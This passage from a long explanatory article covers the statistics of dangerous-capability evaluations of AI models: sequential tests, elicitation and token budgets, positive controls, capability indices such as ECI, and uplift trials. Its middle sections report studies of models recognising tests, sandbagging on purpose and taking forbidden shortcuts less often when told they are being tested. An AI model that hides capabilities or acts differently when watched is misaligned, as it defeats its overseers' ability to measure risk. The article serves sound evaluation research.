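flag the model when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

clear the model when the ratio falls to 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19

The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each failure by 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.918. From the start, 35 straight failures bring the ratio down to 1/19 and clear the model, while two straight successes raise it to 25 and flag the model.

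| Successes so far | Flags the model if the last one comes by | Clears the model once total attempts reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 |
| 1 | – | 55 |
| 2 | Attempt 5 | 75 |
| 3 | Attempt 25 | 95 |

About half of models with a 2% success rate would fail 35 times in a row, compared with 2.5% of those with a 10% rate. A fixed test with the same error limits needs 89 attempts and flags a model that succeeds five or more times. When the true rate is 2%, the sequential test needs a little over 50 attempts on average, about 40% fewer.

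This agrees with *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026), which reports that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. The paper treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator names a success rate that would matter for policy, assumes that the model reaches it, and claims absence only if the results would then be too unlikely. When the paper applies this standard to published data, several widely cited findings of absence rest on too few trials for the thresholds that their policy claims implied.

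The savings depend on the two rates being far apart. A model with a true rate of 5% is about equally likely to be flagged or cleared, and the result won't show that its rate is between the two. The procedure also has to stay the same throughout. If the evaluators find a better prompt after 20 failures, those failures came from a weaker test and the count should start again.

Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which creates more chances for error. If ten dangerous capabilities are all present at exactly the rate that matters, and each test has a 5% chance of missing one, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will miss. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. Ruling out a 10% success rate would then take 51 straight failures per capability instead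 of 29. Simes' method considers the results together, in order of strength, and is less strict when several of them are strong. Claims about individual capabilities need a correction for misses, but a single claim that all ten are absent does not, because it can be wrong only if a test misses a capability that is present, and each test has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

### Why more failures stop helping

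All these calculations assume that a capable model has a fair chance of succeeding on each attempt. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the test as a whole cannot bring the capability out, so that even a capable model fails every time. Otherwise a capable model succeeds on 10% of attempts, and a model without the capability never does. An evaluator who starts at a 20% probability that the model is capable would then reach these probabilities:

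| Attempts, all failed | If the test is known to work | If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| 35 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 100 | Below 0.001% | 2.4% |
| 500 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After about 100 failures, further attempts add almost nothing. Bad luck no longer plausibly explains the failures, so if the model is capable, the test must be broken. The probability of a broken test is 0.1, and the likelihood ratio cannot fall below that however many attempts the evaluators make. To lower the ratio further, they have to improve the test or find out whether it works.

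### Elicitation and computing budgets

Barnett and Thiergart describe a test that underestimated a model's ability. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software attacks, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type, in which a program writes past the end of its memory. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools and working methods, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Adding questions to the original set-up would have made the 5% estimate more precise without revealing this ability.

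They argue that evaluators have no principled way to know when elicitation is as good as it could be. To assess misuse by people, though, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could, and they may have advantages, such as a version without safety training or the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. A null result from a well-resourced team can then support the claim that amateurs couldn't elicit the capability either, provided that they don't obtain the model's weights. It is much weaker evidence about what a state's intelligence service could elicit, or about what a model could do on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

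A cap on computing power has a similar effect to weak tools. An evaluation normally ends when a model has used a set number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. The models could also submit repeated answers, and in some conditions they received feedback on whether their answers were right. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, mathematics, terminal-based computing tasks and difficult academic questions. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets, so a fixed cap can hide more capability with each generation.

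*More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) account of this work, measures the effect by time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For the best models on AISI's short cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. In an earlier AISI analysis, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

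Evaluators can check a low score by plotting it against the token budget to see whether it is still rising when the run stops. If it is, the final score is only a lower bound. If it has levelled off, the token budget is probably not what limits the score, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that a turn limit or a timeout can also make it level off.

Larger token budgets don't improve scores on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) estimated that a much larger budget would bring one model only negligible gains on Cybench, a set of security challenges. But the experiments behind that estimate used 2.5 and 5 million tokens,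 so they could not have revealed successes like those AISI found beyond 10 million.

An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete the "Cooling Tower" range, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but this would have been a poor basis for ruling the capability out. AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. The model's performance on AISI's ranges was also still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version later became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. The two versions differed, so the earlier one may still have lacked the ability.

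### Models that recognise a test

Better tools and larger budgets help if the model is trying to succeed. A score is harder to interpret if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

Researchers measure this ability by showing a model records of conversations and asking which come from tests and which from real use. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025 and found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks that involve many steps and tools. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured values between 0.76 and 0.89 across 12 more recent models, using a different collection of conversations. Within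 each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model scored highest.

These values are best read as an upper limit on what models notice by themselves, because the researchers asked them directly. In a study reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the reasoning of six OpenAI models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 23% of comparable real use. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Such remarks probably undercount recognition, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

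When a model recognises that it is being tested, its score doesn't shift in a predictable direction. The OpenAI study used a safety test of whether models respected warnings, and all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded in 61% of runs where they guessed the purpose correctly and 23% of runs where they assumed an opposing purpose. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the study measured behaviour, not capability. Still, the results are a reason not to correct for recognition by adding a fixed number of points to a score.

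Recognition may also vary between kinds of test. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability. According to the summary in METR's *Notes* from November 2026, recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. Sometimes evaluators decline to draw a conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, cited strong test recognition as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

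### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose. Researchers have shown that leading models can do this selectively when instructed to, and a 2024 study of scheming reported some cases where models did it without being told to. It is much less clear how often this happens in real tests of dangerous capabilities, partly because a model that successfully hides an ability looks the same as one that lacks it.

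Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with patients who exaggerate memory loss, and they test these patients with multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as a guesser, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and avoids them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser averages 25 correct and scores 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests, so a model that scored 12 would deserve suspicion.

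A score below chance can reveal hidden knowledge, but *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform did not score below chance. A score at chance therefore doesn't rule out hidden knowledge. Larger models might behave differently, but many tests of dangerous capabilities don't use multiple-choice questions, so this check wouldn't apply to them.

Further training is a more promising remedy. The developer trains the model on examples of the task, even mediocre ones, and then rewards it for better results. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, describes a study in which this training recovered 86% to 99% of capabilities that models had withheld. It failed when a model was aware of the training. The method also requires examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply these for an attack method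 that humans have not yet discovered.

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, doubts that running many different tests adds much, because weak elicitation, recognition of the tests and possible underperformance affect many of them together. Kaur makes a related argument in terms of information. If a model decides how to behave once it infers that it is being tested, every later result depends on that one decision, and the results together can't reveal more than the decision allows. In the calculation with 500 failures, a second test would lower the 2.4% floor only if it could work when the first was broken.

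### Checking that the test works

Evaluators check that a test can detect a capability by running it on a positive control, a model known to have that capability. If the control scores low, low scores from other models can't rule the capability out. Chemists testing for a poison likewise run the test on a sample known to contain it.

Kaur shows where the control enters the calculation. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure produces a success if the model is capable, and q₀ the probability if it is not. After n independent failures:

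likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The control supplies an estimate of q₁, the procedure's success rate with capable models. Without that estimate, the evaluator cannot tell how much evidence a failure provides. Suppose q₀, the success rate with models that lack the capability, is 10%. If an expert team using the procedure succeeds with 90% of capable models, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. A benchmark with harm rates of 0.1% for capable models and 0.05% for others would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If the team succeeds with only 15% of capable models, its failure barely changes the odds. The campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because each prompt builds on the last. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but that almost none publish the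 resulting success rate.

A control is only useful if it behaves in the test as a capable version of the tested model would. In the earlier case, the dangerous rate was 10% and the acceptable rate was 2%. Suppose the 10% came from a control, the evaluator started at a 20% probability that the new model was dangerous, and the model then failed 35 times.

| Success rate in the test, if the new model is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is dangerous |
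|---|---|---|
| 10%, like the control | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| 2% | 1 | 20% |

If the new model would show its ability only half as often as the control, an evaluator who relies on the control reports 1.3% when the correct figure is 7.8%. If the new model would succeed only 2% of the time, its 35 failures carry no information, even though the sequential test has formally cleared the model.

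An older model from the same family is a convenient control, but successive models can react differently to a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results, which come from a couple of days' work on a single scenario, very tentative. They show that evaluators can't assume a newer model will react to a test as its predecessor did, but not that Fable 5.2 hides capabilities, because the experiment measured cheating. Li and colleagues found a milder form of the problem, in which questions that drew out one model's ability to recognise tests sometimes did much worse with another.

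As a control, researchers can also train a model to have a capability and conceal it, then check whether evaluators find it. Redwood Research notes that evaluators have often succeeded, though they failed in one recent case, and that it is unclear how far success with purpose-built models carries over to real ones. A capability acquired in ordinary training might be harder to draw out than one that researchers trained in deliberately.

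The most worrying thresholds may have no control, because no existing model is known to have the capability. Human experts can show that a task is solvable, but not that the test would draw the ability out of a model. Evaluators can instead test for an easier skill that the dangerous capability requires. Existing models and people can pass such a test, so they can serve as controls. A model that fails at basic laboratory troubleshooting, for example, is unlikely to guide someone through a far harder project. Barnett and Thiergart caution that the easier skill might not appear noticeably earlier than the dangerous one, so a failure is stronger evidence about the tested model than about its successor.

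Easy tests are also the ones models stop failing first. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly this happened with Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored 79%. A high score didn't prove the model was dangerous, but developers could no longer cite a low one as evidence of safety. They had to move to longer and harder tasks, which a fixed computing budget is most likely to cut short.

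## Combining many benchmarks into one estimate

When a developer replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the old and new scores can't be compared directly. If last year's model scored 90% on the old test and this year's model scores 30% on the new one, those figures don't show which model is more capable, or by how much. This problem is common because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, addresses this problem by estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. It comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

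### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every AI model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The three numbers predict the model's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability around that point, and it is steeper when the tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

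Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Their data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit does not use release dates or training budgets.

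The scores alone don't determine the scale. If the program added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would every predicted score. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties and halving all slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. An analyst therefore has to set the scale with a reference, called an anchor. Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

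The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to regularly updated data. Its scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale is set by the freezing and boiling points of water. A model with an ECI of 140 is halfway between the two, and scores have meaning only through such comparisons.

### Linking old tests to new ones

A common scale also requires some models that have been tested on both old and new benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. By the formula, its capability is 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. A second model that was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50% is then 10 points more capable than the first, and its expected score on the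 old benchmark is 88%. If no model had been tested on both, an analyst could shift all the new results up or down the scale by any amount and they would fit equally well.

If each of the linking model's two scores has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the estimated distance between the benchmarks has a standard error of about 3.6 index points. Any error in that distance shifts the estimates for all models scored only on the new benchmark in the same direction. Using ten linking models with independent errors would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points. To keep the links strong, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

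### Scores near the ceiling

The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends, so a percentage point of score corresponds to a different amount of capability at each level. The expected score changes with capability at this rate:

change in score per index point = slope × score × (1 − score)

With a slope of 0.1 and a score of 50%, the rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points per index point, so one percentage point of score corresponds to 0.4 index points. At a score of 98%, the rate is 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.2 percentage points per index point. One percentage point of score then corresponds to about 5 index points, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

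| Score | Index points per percentage point of score | Standard error with 100 independent questions, in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 98% | 5.1 | 7.1 |

The standard error falls from 5 percentage points at a score of 50% to 1.4 at 98%, but it more than triples when measured in index points. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula for the information in one question, which is the slope squared × score × (1 − score). By that formula, a test on which a model scores 98% needs about 13 times as many questions to estimate the model's index value as precisely as one on which it scores 50%.

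Faulty questions make this worse. If the answer key is wrong for 2 questions in 100, a perfect model scores about 98%, but a model well short of perfect may score the same. A score of 98% therefore sets no upper limit on a model's capability.

Conversions near the ceiling also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. The line fitted slightly better, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%, and the two were about equally good at predicting scores left out of the fit. But for a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 98% puts a model 39 points above the benchmark's difficulty on the logistic curve and only 19 points above it on a straight line that is equally steep in the middle.

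Real benchmarks differ a good deal in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 index points to raise its expected score on WeirdML from 20% to 80%, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models close to its difficulty well, but it saturates sooner.

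Very hard tests have the opposite weakness, because when almost every model scores near zero, the data come from the flat bottom of the curve and hardly constrain the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. The current version of ECI lists a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as those for guessing. Every listed model therefore has some scores from the informative part of the curve, but possibly as few as four.

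### Ten tests that agree

Suppose a model takes ten benchmarks, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the model being above a threshold. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But benchmarks often share sources of error. They may use the same question format, draw on the same textbooks, or reward a style of answer that one company trains for. If these errors have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect from the earlier discussion of grouped questions is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The ten benchmarks then carry as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and the combined ratio is about 7. Adding more such benchmarks could never raise the ratio above 9.

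The relevant correlation is the one that remains after accounting for capability. Scores on different tests should rise together if a common ability drives them, so a high correlation between raw scores does not measure how much of the agreement is shared error. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a scale like ECI to 4,605 scores from 782 models to measure how fast AI services have become cheaper at constant capability. The ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones ranked models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.81 between pairs. But different benchmarks covered such different sets of models that Zhu could not analyse the remaining errors.

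Krumdick and colleagues had more complete data, with 65 models that had all answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method used a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions to predict its scores on 112 unseen tasks, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Using 128 questions lowered the error only to below 6 points, so most of the extra questions evidently added little new information.

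An index can easily overcount repeated evidence. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two would roughly double its weight in their fit without adding any new questions. ECI's current model estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark but includes no term for errors that several benchmarks share, so its intervals are likely to be too narrow where such errors are large. One check is to refit the index without a whole group of similar benchmarks and see how much a model's score changes.

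### One number for uneven abilities

Describing each model by a single capability number is a strong simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, but it predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their statistical model explains 81% of the variation on average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for common patterns in the results of several thousand models. Three combinations of scores captured about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with the computing power used in training. This suggests that added computing power mostly improves one broad ability. However, the study covered only six benchmarks, which makes the 95% less impressive.

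Departures from a single ability score follow a pattern. In Ho and colleagues' data, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In an earlier analysis of nearly the same data, a second factor, called "Claudiness", was needed to describe models that were strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. The gap in mathematics may have begun to close by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) puts the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 within one point of their general ECI, while the advantage in software engineering remained.

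Krumdick and colleagues found that a statistical model with several abilities, plus a general one common to all questions, predicted performance on unseen tasks more accurately than a single-ability model. This result supports a general factor but also shows that it leaves out useful information. The evidence comes mainly from AI models without extended reasoning, because the main analysis excluded models with extended reasoning due to their cost.

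A more basic objection is that the general factor may largely reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that ordinary factor models go wrong because they omit size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so factor analysis finds one dominant factor that mostly tracks parameter count. In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn determine the scores, with some measurement error.

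Kearns fitted this model to results from a public leaderboard of open models. It did better than the ordinary factor model on measures that reward a good fit with few parameters, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. A general index that tracks size will still predict most scores if size improves most abilities together. It would be least accurate for a small model trained intensively for one skill, and such training is one way a dangerous ability could arise unnoticed.

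Suppose that nine benchmarks place a model at 145 and a hacking benchmark places it at 165. If all ten have about the same weight, the index will be near 147. For a harder hacking test with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1, that index predicts a score of 31%, while the model's hacking ability of 165 predicts 73%. An evaluator who used the general index to decide whether to run the harder test might well skip it.

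The choice of benchmarks makes this kind of oversight more likely. Only one of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, Cybench, tests hacking, and most models scored low on it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field. A low general index therefore can't rule out a specific dangerous skill. Separate indices for each field help if the field has enough tests. It also helps to check where a model scores far above what its general index predicts.

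### Contamination and training for the test

Contamination (benchmark questions leaking into the training data) inflates scores and any index built from them. Developers can also inflate the index by training heavily on similar tasks or by publishing only favourable results.

Ho and colleagues looked for this by separating recent benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score from the rest. They treated the first set as tests that developers might optimise for. They estimated every model's capability from each set separately, and repeated the comparison with different benchmarks as the anchor. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on average in the first set, which is about 3 points on the ECI scale, judging by the distance between its two anchor models.

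They used a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the difference. For each anchor, they divided the benchmarks at random 100 times and counted how often the split produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. This happened in 10% to 37% of splits, depending on the anchor, and in 22% on average, so the difference was not statistically significant. With fewer than 20 benchmarks, the test would probably have missed a moderate effect. The original division is also crude, because publishing a score on a benchmark isn't the same as training for it.

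This method can't detect inflation that raises every model's score on a benchmark to the same degree. The fit treats the benchmark as easier and the estimated capabilities hardly change, so the inflation has little effect on comparisons between models. But if newer models have had more exposure to the benchmark than older ones, the inflation looks like progress.

Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination in a single case, using MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. All the models they examined were released after MATH-500, so any of them could have trained on its questions, but only models released after the competition could have trained on the AIME questions. The researchers predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score and checked whether the later models did better than predicted. Among the 90 models, the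 later ones did slightly better, but the p-value was 0.15, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. They conclude that there is no clear evidence of contamination, though a modest amount remains possible. If the newer models had also trained on more of MATH-500, this comparison would understate the inflation on AIME.

Zhu found stronger signs of trouble in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Seven of these benchmarks were older than nearly all the models, so Zhu couldn't compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication. Zhu instead grouped models by release year and tested whether a benchmark was easier for models from some years than for equally capable models, by Zhu's estimates, from other years. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test this way failed. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would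 other changes in how developers train models. Developers themselves reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others.

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect benchmarks. The distances between models changed, but their ranking barely did, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated annual fall in prices at constant capability shrank from 59% to 32%. Under the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in the estimates, it shrank only from 40% to 29%, and the change was not statistically significant. An index can therefore rank models reliably but still be wrong about the distances between them, which are needed to decide how close a model is to a threshold.

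### Carrying the uncertainty forward

An estimated capability is often an input to another calculation, such as a trend or a forecast. If the analyst enters only the best estimate, its error disappears from the final result. Zhu's method in the pre-specified analysis keeps it. For each model, the fitted scale yields a range of capabilities that are consistent with its scores. Zhu drew 20 values from that range for every model, ran the entire price calculation 20 times, and combined the results with a formula known as Rubin's rules:

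total variance = average variance within a run + (1 + 1/20) × variance between runs

Suppose each run estimates a quantity with a standard error of 2, and the estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3. The total variance is 4 + 1.05 × 9 = 13.45, so the standard error is 3.7, whereas an analyst who used only the best estimates would have reported 2.

The draws can also shift the result. Zhu generated them from benchmark scores alone, which weakened the estimated relationship between capability and price to 0.61 times its strength with the best estimates. Using such draws to relate capability to another outcome, such as success in a simulated attack, would also weaken the estimated relationship. To avoid this, the analyst has to use the outcome when generating the draws.

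Zhu also tried regression calibration, which pulls each noisy estimate towards the average for models that came onto the market in the same month. An estimate with the median standard error of 0.135 keeps about 94% of its distance from that average, while one with a standard error of 1 keeps about 22%. This adjustment is reasonable for a typical model, but it could hide the jump that evaluators are looking for if a new model is far ahead of its contemporaries and has few benchmark scores. Regression calibration put the annual fall in prices at 53%, between the 40% from the draws and the 59% from the best estimates. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data.

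Draws should cover all models jointly, because errors in linking benchmarks affect many models at once. Suppose two new models each have a standard error of 4 points, and the same uncertain link alone would give each a standard error of 3.6 points. The link error cancels when the two are compared, so their difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Drawing their capabilities separately would give 5.7 points.

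The median standard error fell from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, although Zhu had expected saturation to give the most capable models the largest errors. One reason is that companies and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. But Zhu's statistical model also assumes the same amount of noise at every level once scores are converted to the logistic scale, so it treats a score of 98% as just as informative as a score of 50%. ECI's current model, by contrast, allows for the loss of information near the ceiling. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model's ECI, which describes the model's position relative to the two anchors.

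### ECI and Anthropic's version

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, AECI, with its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its internal benchmarks. These details come from *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluation of that model, a companion page titled *Epoch AI*, and Epoch AI's *Overview*.

| | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
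| Benchmarks | 41 | Hundreds, mostly internal |
| Models | Models from many developers with enough scores | About 300, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset |
| Published results | A value for each model, with an interval | A plot |

Questions in internal benchmarks are less likely to have leaked into training data, and Anthropic can write new benchmarks when the old ones saturate. But it still had too few hard benchmarks, and because most were easier than Mythos Preview's level, the model's position on the scale was less certain. According to the summary, different reasonable selections of benchmarks can also make the model's strengths more or less prominent.

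Outsiders can't check how much such choices matter for AECI, because they have neither the internal tests nor the scores. Even the index values are hard to obtain, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off a plot. ECI's scores are published, so anyone can refit the index with different benchmarks. Epoch AI also runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of developers reporting only their best scores.

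An AECI value isn't comparable with an ECI value. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak. An error in that link would shift the AECI values of models known mainly from internal tests up or down together. The error would largely cancel when Anthropic compares those models with one another, but not when someone compares them with models on Epoch AI's scale. Even if both indices gave the same two models the values 130 and 150, the scales could diverge above 150, where the newest models are.

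## Where the danger line lies on the score scale

Even if an evaluator knew a model's latent capability exactly, with no noise from questions, prompts or graders, they couldn't say whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, because they would still be uncertain where the danger line is.

If beliefs about the capability and about the line both follow bell curves, and the errors in the two are unrelated, then the distance between them also follows a bell curve. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The model has crossed the threshold if this distance is above zero, so:

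probability of having crossed = Φ((mean capability − mean line) / √(variance of capability + variance of line))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It is 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2.

If a model's estimated capability is 1 unit above the estimated line, with a standard deviation of 1 for the capability and 2 for the line, the probability that it has crossed is Φ(1/√5), or about 67%. Removing all measurement error from the capability estimate would raise this only to Φ(1/2), or about 69%. Removing the uncertainty about the line instead would raise it to 84%.

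| Estimated capability minus estimated line | Both uncertain | Capability known exactly | Line known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4% | 2% | Below 0.01% |
| −2 | 19% | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 69% | 84% |
| 2 | 81% | 84% | 98% |
| 4 | 96% | 98% | Above 99.99% |

More benchmark questions can at best move an evaluator from the second column to the third. To be 95% sure that a model has crossed the line, the evaluator needs the model's estimated capability to be 3.7 units above the estimated line. Even measuring capability perfectly would only reduce this distance to 3.3 units.

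An error in the line's position also affects every model in the same way, so testing more models won't average it out. If evaluators have placed the line 2 units too high, they will underestimate the danger of every model they test. To reduce the error, they need evidence that connects scores to what people or models can do in the world.

### Comparison with a model already judged safe

A developer does not always need to locate the line. The Frontier Model Forum describes relative capability assessments, which compare a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough to release. For example, the developer might check whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. If the earlier judgement was right and the benchmarks track the dangerous ability, the new model is below the line.

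Comparing a model with a reference model already found to be below the danger line can only support the conclusion that the new model is below it too. A model that scores higher than the reference is outside the range already checked, but it may still be far from dangerous. The most capable models matter most here, and there is no stronger model to compare them with.

Knowing that an older model is safe makes it a little less likely that a newer one has crossed the line, because it rules out the lowest positions for the line. This effect shrinks quickly as capability grows. If an evaluator thinks the line is at 155 on some index, with a standard deviation of 10, and then learns that a model at 150 is below it, the probability that a new model at 160 has crossed falls from 69% to 55%. For a new model at 170, it falls only from 93% to 90%.

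### Uplift trials

An uplift trial tests whether people achieve more with a model than without it, so it is a direct way to connect a model's scores with a real outcome. The research group Active Site ran the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

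Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers had chosen the main outcome in advance, which was success at all three central tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles). Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2% of that group), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

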